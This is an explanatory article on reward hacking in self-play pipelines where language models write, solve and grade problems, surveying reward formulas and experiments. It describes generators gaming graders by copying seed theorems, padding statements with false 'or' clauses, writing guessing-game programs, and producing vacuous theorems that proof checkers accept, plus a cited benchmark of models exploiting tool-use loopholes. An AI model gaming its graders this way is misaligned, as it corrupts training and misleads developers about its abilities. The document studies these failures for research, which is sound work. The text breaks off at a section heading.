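# Reward hacking and gaming of automatic graders when language models write training and evaluation problems

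## How problem writing, solving and grading fit together

Developers improve and test language models by setting them problems, such as equations to solve, theorems to prove and functions to write. People used to write nearly all of these problems or take them from exams and competition archives, but language models now write many of them. Good human-written problems are slow and expensive to collect, and Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Absolute Zero* that building large, high-quality sets may soon become unsustainable as models improve. Grading is automatic too, because human markers could not keep up with a training run. People look at very little of this process, so a broken problem or a wrong mark can go unnoticed while the scores keep rising.

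The pipeline has three roles. The generator, also called the proposer, conjecturer or challenger, writes problems. The solver attempts them. The grader decides whether each attempt is right. It may be a program that runs code, a proof checker, a vote among several attempts, or a judge, which is a language model that reads and marks the answer. Many graders compare the attempt with an answer key, which is a stored answer or a set of tests. Often one model is both generator and solver, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but a different prompt for each role. The solve rate links the three roles. *CompassPlay* (2026) defines the solve rate s as the average grade over k attempts at a problem, where the grader marks each one 1 or 0.

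Developers use the problems and grades in two ways. In training, the grades change the solver and sometimes the generator, so the solver learns something false or useless from a faulty problem. In evaluation, the problems make up a benchmark and the grades add up to a published score, so a faulty problem makes that score a less accurate measure of what a model can do.

Grades usually change a model through reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a reward function gives the answer a numerical reward, and an update to the weights makes highly rewarded answers more probable. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a one-step problem, with one question, one response and one reward. The model need not see a worked solution. Its only feedback is the reward, so it learns to produce whatever answers increase it.

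A raw reward carries little information because a solver can get a right answer just because the problem is easy. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from 2024, the baseline comes from other attempts at the same problem. If the solver gets three of eight attempts right, the mean reward is 0.375. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, or about +1.29 for a right answer and −0.77 for a wrong one. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem. A generator is therefore useful for this kind of training only when it writes problems that the solver gets right some of the time, and most rewards for generators are designed to favor such problems.

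The idea of having one learner invent tasks for another predates language models. Zhao and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of the early 2000s, in which one agent invented questions for a second to answer. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) gave the scheme its present name. Self-play here means training in which a generator writes problems for a solver and one or both learn from the results. In the 2017 paper, two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling an agent in a maze or another simulated world. Alice sets a task by carrying it out, and Bob must then undo or repeat it. Alice's reward is proportional to max(0, t_B − t_A), the time Bob takes minus the time Alice took, so Alice does best by setting the simplest task that Bob cannot yet complete. The task is known to be feasible because Alice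 has just performed it. A language model, by contrast, can write an exam question that it cannot answer or that has no answer. In 2022 researchers began to use language models to write instruction data for training other models and, separately, questions for evaluating them. Self-play that starts from no human-written problems arrived for language models in 2025, with *Absolute Zero* in May and *Self-Questioning Language Models* in August.

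### One round of Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero* one model plays generator and solver, and a Python executor supplies the answer keys and does the grading. The run starts from a single seed, a program that returns its input unchanged. Each round begins when the generator sees six programs from earlier rounds, along with an instruction to write something different. Suppose it writes this (an invented example):

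```python
def f(xs, k):
    kept = [x for x in xs if x % k == 0]
    return sum(kept) * len(xs)
```

The generator also writes an input, the list [3, 4, 6, 9] with k = 3. The executor runs the program and checks that it returns something without an error. It rejects programs that use any module on a forbidden list, and it runs the program a second time to confirm that the output does not change. Here the program keeps 3, 6 and 9, adds them to get 18, and multiplies by 4, the number of items in the original list. The output, 72, becomes the answer key, so the generator did not have to supply the answer. The program, input and output then join a store of past problems, whether or not the problem goes on to earn any reward, and later rounds draw their examples from that store.

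The solver supplies the missing part of each problem. In a deduction problem, it receives the program and the input and predicts the output. In an abduction problem, it receives the program and the output 72 and must find an input that produces it. The executor accepts any input that works, so the list [72] with k = 1 is correct, and it is much easier to find than the original input. For an induction problem, the generator picks a stored program and writes new inputs and a short message about the program. The executor then fills in the outputs. The solver receives the message and half of the input-output pairs, and must write a program that reproduces the hidden half too.

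In the deduction version, the system estimates the problem's difficulty by having the solver try it eight times. If three attempts give the correct answer, 72, and five give 54 because they multiply by three, the count of numbers kept, instead of four, the length of the list, the solve rate s is 0.375. The generator's reward is 1 − s, or 0.625. It would be zero if the solver always failed or always succeeded. As solver, the model earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a malformed one. A proposal that fails the executor's checks also counts as malformed. The update then changes the shared weights using the rewards from both roles. Zhao and colleagues compute a baseline for each of the six combinations of role and problem type, instead of one for each problem as in GRPO.

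The method works, at least on the small models trained with it. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems.

### Reward hacking

The generator's reward is supposed to capture how much the solver would improve by training on the problem. The formula 1 − s is a proxy for that improvement, which nobody measures directly in such a run. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose.

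Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined this formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies (ways of behaving) where the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

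The reward in *Absolute Zero* is hackable in this sense. A generator could write programs that push a number through thousands of multiplications and return one of four values. The programs run, give the same output when run twice, and have correct answer keys, but the solver can only guess and is right a quarter of the time. Over eight attempts the expected reward is about 0.65, rather than 0.75, because in one case out of ten no guess is right and the reward falls to zero. A generator that writes sensible problems with a solve rate of one half gets about 0.50. The proxy reward is therefore higher for the guessing games, even though the solver learns next to nothing from them.

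Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant and so gives no guidance. This is less worrying than it sounds, because two rewards count as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if training would never find those policies. Skalse and colleagues describe their definitions as conservative.

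Checking answers with a program narrows the gap between what is rewarded and what is wanted, but doesn't close it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that unit tests and mathematics checkers assess only the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning scores the same as a sound derivation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "reward hacking" to cover several separate mechanisms, including exploiting a learned reward, passing the visible tests without solving the task, and tampering with the environment in which the code runs. It also includes neglecting qualities that nobody measures, which a model can do without trying to game the grader.

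### Training pressure and selection

A generator can learn to exploit its reward only if the pipeline uses that reward to update it. *Absolute Zero* does this, so if guessing games score well in one round, the generator writes more of them in the next, and their share can grow for as long as the run lasts. Many other pipelines keep the generator fixed, have it write many drafts, and keep the drafts that pass a filter. Because the filter's results don't update the generator, it cannot get better at getting bad drafts through.

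Selection can still concentrate errors. Suppose a fixed generator writes 1,000 problems, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and a filter keeps the problems the solver usually fails, to make a hard set. A correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong, so perhaps 45 of the 50 survive. Perhaps a fifth of the 950 sound problems, or 190, are hard enough to survive too. The share of problems with wrong keys then rises from 5% of the drafts to 19% of the final set. These numbers are invented, but the effect appears whenever faulty problems pass the filter more often than sound ones. An auditor who found the 19% error rate might suspect the generator of gaming the filter, even though filtering alone caused the increase.

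*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. This helps to explain why training a generator is more dangerous than filtering its output. If the generator is fixed, the filter works on problems from a distribution on which someone could have checked the correlation. Training moves the generator to a different distribution, where the correlation may not hold. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because a team that repeatedly fine-tunes its generator on the problems that survive a filter is also training it, only more slowly.

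The argument that training leads models to exploit loopholes is stronger than the direct evidence for it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark of reward hacking in tool use, on which the model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive, which seems right because the result covers one model family under one protocol, and the models were attempting tasks rather than writing them.

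Training the generator seems to bring only a modest benefit so far. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the solver's role, the average score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both roles and 39.8 before training. Chen and colleagues compared a generator that they updated every five steps with one that they never updated. On three-digit multiplication, the solver rose from 79.1% to 94.8% with updates and 93.4% without. On linear equations, it rose from 44.0% to 60.0% with updates and 56.3% without. The updates accounted for most of the gain only on programming problems, where the solver rose from 32.0% to 39.1% with updates and 34.3% without. These percentages are averages of the best test accuracy that each of three runs reached in 100 steps, which inflates them all. Still, both experiments suggest that a team could give up the trained generator, and the exploits that may come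 with it, with a fairly small loss of performance on mathematics of this level.

### Where the pipeline fails

Things go wrong in four places: the problem, the answer key, the judge, and the reading of the final score.

A problem can pass every check and still be worthless. Zhao and colleagues asked the generator to build new programs out of one to three earlier ones, hoping the difficulty would accumulate. Often it wrote a program that called the old one and returned the result unchanged, so that f(g(x)) was simply g(x). They leave open whether training encouraged this or the model would have done it anyway, and the two explanations call for different remedies. They also found programs whose global variables gave away the answer. Performance on the self-play problems fell when they removed those variables, and they ended up keeping them, so an obvious flaw in a problem does not always do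 much harm.

*Absolute Zero* avoids wrong answer keys because its executor runs each program and uses the output as the key. Most subjects have no executor. For arithmetic and algebra, Chen and colleagues decided against letting the generator supply the answers, because the generator and solver are the same model and equally prone to error. They used a majority vote instead, taking the solver's most frequent answer as the key. On one of their sample problems, 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, the solver rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most attempts round down in the same way, 235 becomes the key and the exact answer gets no reward. Because of this risk, *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) treats an unreliable reward signal as the central obstacle to self-play and replaces it with formal verification, in which a proof checker confirms that a program meets its specification.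 This makes the grading reliable, but a sound checker also accepts correct solutions to pointless problems.

A language model used as a judge introduces a different kind of error. Wang and colleagues note that its rewards reflect its blind spots and stylistic preferences, and that training can push the solver towards answers the judge scores highly, whether or not they are correct.

The final score can mislead even when every earlier step worked. The test questions may have reached the training data (contamination), or the model under test may have an advantage because it is related to the model that wrote or judged them (self-bias). The score can also be accurate but its explanation wrong. Chen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded the solver for putting an answer in the expected format, whether or not it was correct. On linear equations, that alone raised accuracy from 44.0% to 55.3%,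 and the full method reached 60.0%. They conclude that the gains in reasoning are genuine, which may well be true of the last five points, but the first eleven required no reward for a correct answer.

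## Choosing what to reward the problem writer for

Most pipelines reward the generator for problems of a suitable difficulty, because a few attempts at each problem are enough to estimate it, whereas measuring learning is slow and takes a lot of compute. Some recent methods add a score for quality, and others try to reward the learning itself.

### Rewards for difficulty

Zhao and colleagues give the generator a reward of 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds. They say they want problems of moderate difficulty, but this formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes do. A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts (s = 1/8) gets 0.875, while one that it gets right four times gets only 0.5.

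Because all eight attempts at a very hard problem often fail, the generator earns more on average from somewhat easier problems. If the solver's true probability of success is q, the generator's expected reward is 1 − q − (1 − q)^8, which peaks when q is about 0.26. The programs that leave the solver guessing among four values (q = 0.25) therefore earn almost the maximum expected reward. More attempts per problem wouldn't fix this. With 64 attempts, the peak moves to a q of about 0.06, so programs that leave the solver guessing among sixteen values would earn close to the maximum.

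*R-Zero* (2025), a self-play method for questions without a reliable answer key, bases the generator's reward on how often the solver's answers agree rather than on whether they are correct. The solver answers each question several times, and the generator earns 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, where p is the share of answers that match the most frequent one. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) adopts this formula and notes that the reward peaks at 50% agreement, so it favors questions near the limit of the solver's competence.

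Agreement can fall to 50% for other reasons. Consider the question "Trees stand every 10 meters along a 100-meter path. How many trees are there?" The answer is 11 if there is a tree at each end and 10 if one end is bare. If the solver's ten answers split evenly between the two, p is 0.5 and the generator earns the full reward of 1. A sound but hard question also earns 1 if the solver finds the right answer five times and makes five different mistakes. So does a question on which the solver makes the same mistake five times and its other five answers all differ. A nonsensical question that produces ten different answers earns only 0.2, because p is 0.1.

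In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025), the generator writes questions from a document that the solver cannot see and takes the answer key from the same document. The generator's reward is exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02), where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that are right and s(1 − s) is the variance of the solver's marks. The reward is highest when s = 1/2, where the variance reaches its maximum of 0.25. *D²Evo* (2026) instead gives the full reward for any solve rate within a chosen band and a smaller reward outside it.

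The table below lists the values of the solve-rate reward (1 − s), R-Zero's agreement reward and the variance reward for eight attempts at a problem. The left column gives the share of answers that are right or, for the agreement reward, the share that match the most frequent answer.

| Share of attempts | Solve-rate reward | Agreement reward | Variance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur | 0.04 |
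| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

For a problem with a share of 1/8, the formulas give rewards that differ by more than a factor of three. But each formula depends on a single number, and *CompassPlay* points out that problems with the same solve rate can exercise quite different skills. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images, objects that R-Zero's reward measures only how uncertain the solver is, not whether the question calls for a tool. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a second number, a bonus for questions on which several variants of the solver disagree with one another. But the variants may well interpret the ambiguous question about the trees differently, and it would then earn the bonus too.

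A generator can also earn the maximum reward with sound problems. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the example of a generator that writes only long multiplication problems. It can lengthen the numbers whenever the solver improves, which keeps the solve rate where the reward is highest. The solver gets better at multiplying for a while, then stops improving, and never practices anything else. Game theory calls this a dominant strategy, because it earns the generator the best possible reward whatever the solver does. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, it makes sense to let self-play explore the consequences of the rules fully. The paper argues that nobody should want this here, because the generator's best strategy is to stay on one narrow kind of problem.

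That argument is theoretical, and rewarding difficulty does evidently produce harder questions. Liu and colleagues gave one early solver questions from generators at successive stages of training, and its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. But the pass rate doesn't show what made the questions harder, and longer multiplications would have lowered it as well.

### Adding a score for quality

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a problem generator with a difficulty reward for long enough to see how the generator would respond. They worked in Lean 4, a formal language for mathematics whose compiler checks every proof, so the grading was about as reliable as automatic grading gets. They aimed to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target theorems, which software had translated into Lean from exercises and competition problems. The solver, the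 generator and a third role called the Guide all started from the weights of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

In each round, the solver attempts every target eight times. For each target it has never proved, the generator reads the theorem and writes one simpler, related statement, which the solver also attempts eight times. The difficulty part of the generator's reward is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate on that statement, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if s is among the top 30% in the batch.

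The Guide reads the target and the new statement and gives three marks. Relevance runs from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the statement has unnecessary premises and 0 if not. The quality score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a floor of zero, and it is zero outright if complexity is 3 or 4. The generator's reward is the difficulty part multiplied by this score, which Bailey and colleagues then rescale within the batch.

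Suppose the solver proves each of two new statements in two of eight attempts, so both have a difficulty reward of 0.75. The first has a single clear conclusion that would help prove the target. It is marked 4 for relevance and 0 for both complexity and redundancy, which gives it a quality score of 7 and a final reward of 7 × 0.75 = 5.25. The second joins four unrelated claims with "or". Its complexity mark is 4, so its final reward is 0. Without the Guide, both would receive 0.75.

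The second kind of statement came to dominate the generated problems when Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide and left the rest of the method unchanged. Fewer than 10% of the target theorems have an "or" in the conclusion, but the share among generated problems rose to over 80%. The average generated conclusion grew to almost ten times the length of a target's. With the Guide in place, both measures stayed close to the targets' values throughout the run.

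The generator probably came to rely on "or" because it makes difficulty easy to adjust. A proof of "A or B or C" needs to establish only one of the claims, so the generator can start with one provable claim and add false ones until the solver succeeds only occasionally. The solver then practices finding the provable claim, which does little to help it prove the target. Bailey and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits another of their observations. The collapse happened about 4 million generations (model outputs) into the run, just as the generator began to produce far more problems that the solver could solve some of the time, which the pipeline counted as improvement.

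Training produced this exploit, rather than a filter letting an error through. Both versions started from the same weights and prompt, but the statements grew long and complex only in the version whose reward ignored complexity.

It did surprisingly little damage to the solver. Bailey and colleagues tracked the cumulative solve rate, which is the share of targets that the solver has proved at least once, and fitted this curve to each run:

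R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the number of generations, R_0 is the starting rate, C_mid and B set the position and steepness of the curve, and A is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute. The fitted ceiling was 65.5% without the Guide and 67.1% with it, a difference of 1.6 points, or about 53 theorems.

Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve for their main run on 100 random halves of its data. The fitted ceiling varied by 1.1%, and they treat smaller differences with caution. The Guide's advantage is slightly larger than that, but when they dropped the last 30% of the data, the ceiling fell by 1.6%, about as much as the Guide's whole effect. Neither check measures how much results would vary between random seeds, and they report no repeated runs. Better evidence for the Guide is that the version with it was ahead at every point in training, although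 this could also happen in a single lucky run.

The version without the Guide still beat plain reinforcement learning, in which the solver trains only on the target theorems. Bailey and colleagues report that the full method's ceiling is 7% above that baseline. If they mean percentage points, training with the degenerate generator achieved about three quarters of the improvement.

The Guide's rubric also benefited from a long test run before the main experiments, which a new project would lack. Bailey and colleagues read the problems generated in that run, noted the flaws and changed the Guide's prompt to mark such problems down. The final prompt gives the top complexity mark to a disjunction (an "or" statement) of three or more largely unrelated clauses. The experiment therefore shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can enforce a rule against a flaw that people have already found, but it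 is weaker evidence that a model would recognize a new flaw unaided. The Guide also doesn't learn during the run. Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to be insufficient for the hardest problems, because what makes a problem helpful will change as the solver improves.

### Targets and frozen generators

Showing the generator an unsolved target mattered more than scoring its work. In another version, Bailey and colleagues asked the generator for any interesting theorem from any area of mathematics, without showing it a target, and rewarded difficulty alone. The generator wrote many problems that were hard for the solver, but the solver did no better on the targets than with plain reinforcement learning. This version also lacked the Guide, so the fair comparison is with the version that had targets but no Guide, which ended well above the baseline. In these runs, rewarding difficulty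 helped only when the generator was shown a target.

The simplest way to stop a generator from exploiting its reward is not to train it. The theorem prover AlphaProof used a fixed Gemini model as its generator. When Bailey and colleagues froze their generator, the solver did better than with plain reinforcement learning but worse than with either trained generator, even the one that collapsed into writing "or" statements. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the frozen generator wrote, so fewer of them were useful and the method reverted to plain reinforcement learning. Freezing the generator lowered scores by only a few points in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but their runs lasted 100 steps. Bailey and colleagues went through their targets more than 230 times, and the disadvantage of a frozen generator grows with the length of the run.

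A difficulty reward can also fail because of the solver. Bailey and colleagues tried a different training objective, CISPO, which like GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same problem. CISPO quickly made the solver almost deterministic, so its eight attempts at a problem were nearly identical and either all succeeded or all failed. The generator earns no reward in either case, so it had almost nothing to learn from and stopped improving. The solver's performance ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without any generated problems. Their main runs avoided this by training the solver only on its correct proofs, and only for problems it solved at most half the time.

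With the full method, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets after 6.3 million generations than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family could prove in four attempts at each. By then the small model had made well over a thousand attempts at the theorems it found hardest, while training on them. The comparison shows how much a long run can get out of a small model on a fixed list of problems, but it doesn't show that the small model had become the better prover in general.

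Bailey and colleagues' full method proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning never proved. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the set was chosen so that the baseline scores zero, and the baseline's run was about half as long (4 million generations compared with 8 million). Still, the generated problems helped the solver prove more than a hundred theorems on which plain reinforcement learning had never earned a reward.

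### Measuring the learning gain

The Guide's rating of a problem is another proxy for usefulness. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) rewards the generator for the solver's actual improvement. Its method, SOAR, starts with problems on which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model failed all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces almost no improvement on these problems.

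SOAR trains copies of the solver inside the loop that trains the generator. The generator writes batches of 64 problems with answers. For each batch, a copy of the solver trains on the problems for ten steps and then attempts a sample of 64 hard problems. The batch's reward is the copy's accuracy on that sample minus the original solver's accuracy. If the original solver got one hard problem right and the trained copy gets three right, every problem in the batch earns 2/64, or about 0.03. Sundaram and colleagues repeat each copy's training and average the results to reduce noise. If the average reward over recent rounds exceeds 0.01, the best copy becomes the new solver. Otherwise, they discard the copies.

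The generator learns about the hard problems only through its rewards, so it cannot copy them. It also cannot get much reward from a batch of guessing games or ambiguous questions unless training on them helps with real mathematics.

A model trained directly on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, solved 9.6% of held-out hard problems when given 32 attempts at each. Adding SOAR's best questions to the training raised this by 9.3 points, while giving direct training four times as much compute raised it by only 2.8 points. On a second collection, HARP, SOAR's questions added 4.2 points. Sundaram and colleagues took medians over 6 to 12 runs, which makes these results more reliable than most in this area.

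They also trained three generators with a reward for moderate difficulty instead of the learning gain. Some of these wrote effective questions, but one collapsed, and solvers trained on its questions made little or no progress on any of the collections. Questions written for the difficulty reward were also far less varied. The one collapse shows that the risk is real, but three generators are too few to estimate reliably how often it would happen.

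The questions that earned SOAR's reward were often faulty. Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged that 63% were well posed and only 32.8% had a fully correct answer. One sample question asks for "the value of x" in the equation x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y² and gives the answer 3, although x depends on y. Generators rewarded for difficulty gave correct answers more often (55%) but produced worse solvers. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a solver stuck near zero accuracy, the structure and variety of the questions matter more than the correctness of the answers.

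If the purpose of the reward is to get this solver unstuck, the faulty questions are not reward hacking, because they did help. They would be harmful elsewhere, such as in a benchmark or in training a solver that could already do most of them, because two-thirds of their answer keys are wrong. The finding comes from one small model in one unusual situation and may not hold for a stronger solver.

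SOAR's many small training runs take a lot of compute, which Sundaram and colleagues name as the method's main limitation. The method may also be unnecessary for a team that has even a small set of easier human-written problems. On MATH, SOAR's questions recovered 75% of the gain from adding the collection's 6,750 ordinary training problems, and 128 of those problems chosen at random did about as well as all 6,750.

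### Estimating usefulness from gradients

*CompassPlay*, from September 2026, tries to estimate the learning gain without the extra training runs. It uses the gradient of the solver's loss. The loss falls as the solver makes a given solution more probable, and the gradient describes how the loss changes with each of the model's weights. Let g be the gradient for a new problem with a verified solution, and g_ref the gradient for some reference problems that represent what the solver should learn. A small training step of size η on the new problem lowers the loss on the reference problems by approximately η⟨g, g_ref⟩, where the brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results.

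For example, suppose a model has only two weights and g_ref is (1, 0). A problem with gradient (0.6, 0.8) has an inner product of 0.6 with g_ref, so training on it should help. A problem with gradient (0, 5) has an inner product of zero, so training on it would leave the reference loss unchanged, even though it would change the solver a great deal. Both problems could have a solve rate of one half, in which case a difficulty reward would be the same for each.

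A generator rewarded with the inner product could raise its reward by finding problems with large gradients instead of better-directed ones. A problem with gradient (3, 4) pushes the solver in the same direction as one with gradient (0.6, 0.8), but its inner product is five times as large. *CompassPlay* divides the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients being compared. This gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is the same for either problem. Only problems that the solver gets right in some but not all attempts are eligible for this reward. In one pair of runs, the cosine beat the inner product by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics over the last quarter of training, although the inner product had led on mathematics for much of training.

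The main coding experiment took over the setup of Zhao and colleagues and changed only the generator's reward. The reference was a set of 32 MATH problems with worked solutions, which the generator never saw. These are average accuracies over the last quarter of training:

| Generator's reward | Runs | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only the solver's role trained) | 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
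| Difficulty, 1 − s | 3 | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 3 | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The 1.5-point lead on coding is fairly convincing, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points for gradient alignment and 0.7 for difficulty. The 2.7-point lead on mathematics is less convincing, because the gradient-alignment runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The mathematics benchmarks also include MATH problems, so the gradient-alignment reward steered the solver towards material resembling part of the test, which a difficulty reward doesn't do. Computing the gradients also takes time, so a run needed 95 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. At equal budgets of about 69 GPU-hours, the lead shrinks to 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

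The first two rows bear on difficulty rewards in general. Rewarding the generator for difficulty raised coding accuracy by 1.9 points over giving it no reward, but did not improve mathematics accuracy. Both comparisons are uncertain because the first row comes from a single run. Like the earlier experiments with *Absolute Zero*, they suggest that difficulty rewards bring at most a modest benefit in short runs.

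*CompassPlay* also reports that gradient alignment did better than SOAR with less compute. This is weak evidence about SOAR itself, because the comparison used a reimplementation that departs from the original in five ways and rests on one run of 20 steps. That run used 109 GPU-hours, and the model's coding accuracy fell from 46.6% to 42.2%. The run does illustrate how coarse SOAR's reward is. Each step produced 256 candidate problems but only two to four different reward values, so a worthless problem in a good batch earned the same reward as the problems that had helped the model learn.

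### Copied theorems

The same reward went wrong when *CompassPlay* applied it to theorem proving. The experiment used the 3,323 targets from Bailey and colleagues, but with a different prompt. The generator received a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and wrote a new statement based on it. With no outside set of reference problems, the experiment used the gradient on the seed's proof as the reference.

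A theorem's gradient aligns very well with itself, so the generator could earn a high reward by returning the seed with its variables renamed, and it learned to do this during training. *CompassPlay* counted a statement as a copy if the number of distinct tokens it shared with the seed, divided by the number that appeared in either, exceeded 0.8. By iteration 75, 96% of eligible statements were copies. In a separate check at iteration 39, 77.5% were identical to their seeds after names and spacing were standardized. The figure was 0.3% under a plain difficulty reward, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the copying.

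Bailey and colleagues also show their generator a theorem, but their reward doesn't encourage copying. The solver has never proved the theorem, so a copy will nearly always have a solve rate of zero and receive no reward. The Guide's rubric also gives renamed versions of the target a relevance mark of zero. In the coding experiment, the generator could not have copied the reference problems because they never appeared in its prompt. Copying was rewarded only when the generator could see the problem that defined its reward and the solver could already solve it.

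The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 minus the token overlap with the seed. A renamed copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 then earns 0.095, while a new statement with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.3 earns 0.28 (these numbers are also invented). The share of copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 until the run ended at iteration 150. Because the factor compares only tokens, a generator that restated the seed in different notation would still earn credit for novelty, and a check that standardizes names and spacing wouldn't find such restatements.

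After 150 iterations, the solver had proved 2,031 theorems with the novelty factor and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. With the novelty factor, it reached 2,010 in 93 iterations, using 40% fewer GPU-hours than the difficulty reward needed. Progress slows late in a run of this kind, so a lead of a few theorems corresponds to many iterations saved. *CompassPlay* ran each method once in Lean, so the difference of 21 theorems could easily be chance.

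Each variant of the reward was also run only once. Averaged over checkpoints from iteration 15 to 115, the combined reward was 13.6 theorems ahead of the difficulty reward, the version that mostly copied its seeds was 3.1 ahead of it, and novelty without alignment was 7.9 behind it. A generator that mostly copies old theorems can apparently do about as well as one that writes new theorems of the right difficulty, at least when the solver attempts the unsolved targets directly in every iteration.

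## Rejecting invalid and meaningless problems

A difficulty reward cannot distinguish a hard problem from a broken one, so most pipelines add a validity filter, which some papers call a gate, and use only the generated problems that pass it. These filters mostly run automated checks that need little compute, such as whether code runs or a theorem has correct syntax, and a meaningless problem can pass them all.

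### Problems that pass the checks and mean nothing

The theorem "If n is a whole number greater than 5 and less than 3, then n is prime" is about a number that cannot exist. A proof checker will still accept a proof of it, because the two assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from a contradiction. Logicians call such a theorem vacuously true.

The fault is detectable because the proof never uses the conclusion. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematics into Lean, replaces the conclusion with a placeholder that has no known properties and reruns the proof. This breaks the proof of a meaningful theorem. If the proof still works, as the one above does, the assumptions are most likely contradictory.

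Real contradictions are harder to see. A statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals led to this check. Its translation back into ordinary mathematics had passed as faithful, but a review of the proof found that the statement's assumptions about the order and completeness of the zeros could not all hold. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a similar theorem from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. The theorem assumed that N was the smallest period of a word, which the formal version expressed as no number below N being a period. This included zero, and every word has period zero under the Lean definition, so no word could meet the assumption.

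A difficulty reward gives a vacuous theorem the same credit as a meaningful one that the solver proves equally often. False theorems do less harm in training because no solver can prove them, so they usually earn the generator nothing. A prover can sometimes expose a false theorem by proving its negation. *Ax-Prover* (2025) did this for a machine-translated problem that gave the sum of four primes as 190, although its assumptions required a sum of 17.

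Program specifications can be empty in a similar way. A specification states what a program may assume about its input and what must be true of its output. A verifier then tries to prove that a given program meets the specification for every allowed input. This example is in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures r >= 0 || r < 0
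{
  r := 0;
}
```

The method should return the largest number in a list. But every whole number is either at least zero or below zero, so the "ensures" line rules out nothing, and Dafny verifies a program that always returns 0. A negative test catches this by checking whether the specification rejects a wrong output. This specification accepts 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], so it fails. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, grades model-written specifications with both positive and negative cases. In one of its examples, the model left out every stated condition on the input and wrote "True" instead.

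A program can also lack a stable answer. Suppose the generator writes this and asks what f(["red", "green", "blue"]) returns:

```python
def f(words):
    return list(set(words))[0]
```

A program that returns the first word in a Python set of three words may return "red" on one run and "blue" on the next, because the order of strings in a set depends on numbers that Python normally randomizes each time it starts. *Absolute Zero* runs each program twice, which catches the problem when the outputs differ, provided that Python restarts between runs. If each word is equally likely to come first, the check misses this program a third of the time because both runs return the same word by chance. Five runs would all agree only about once in 81 tries. A program that returns today's date would pass with either two or five runs, unless the date changed between them.

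### Training with and without a filter

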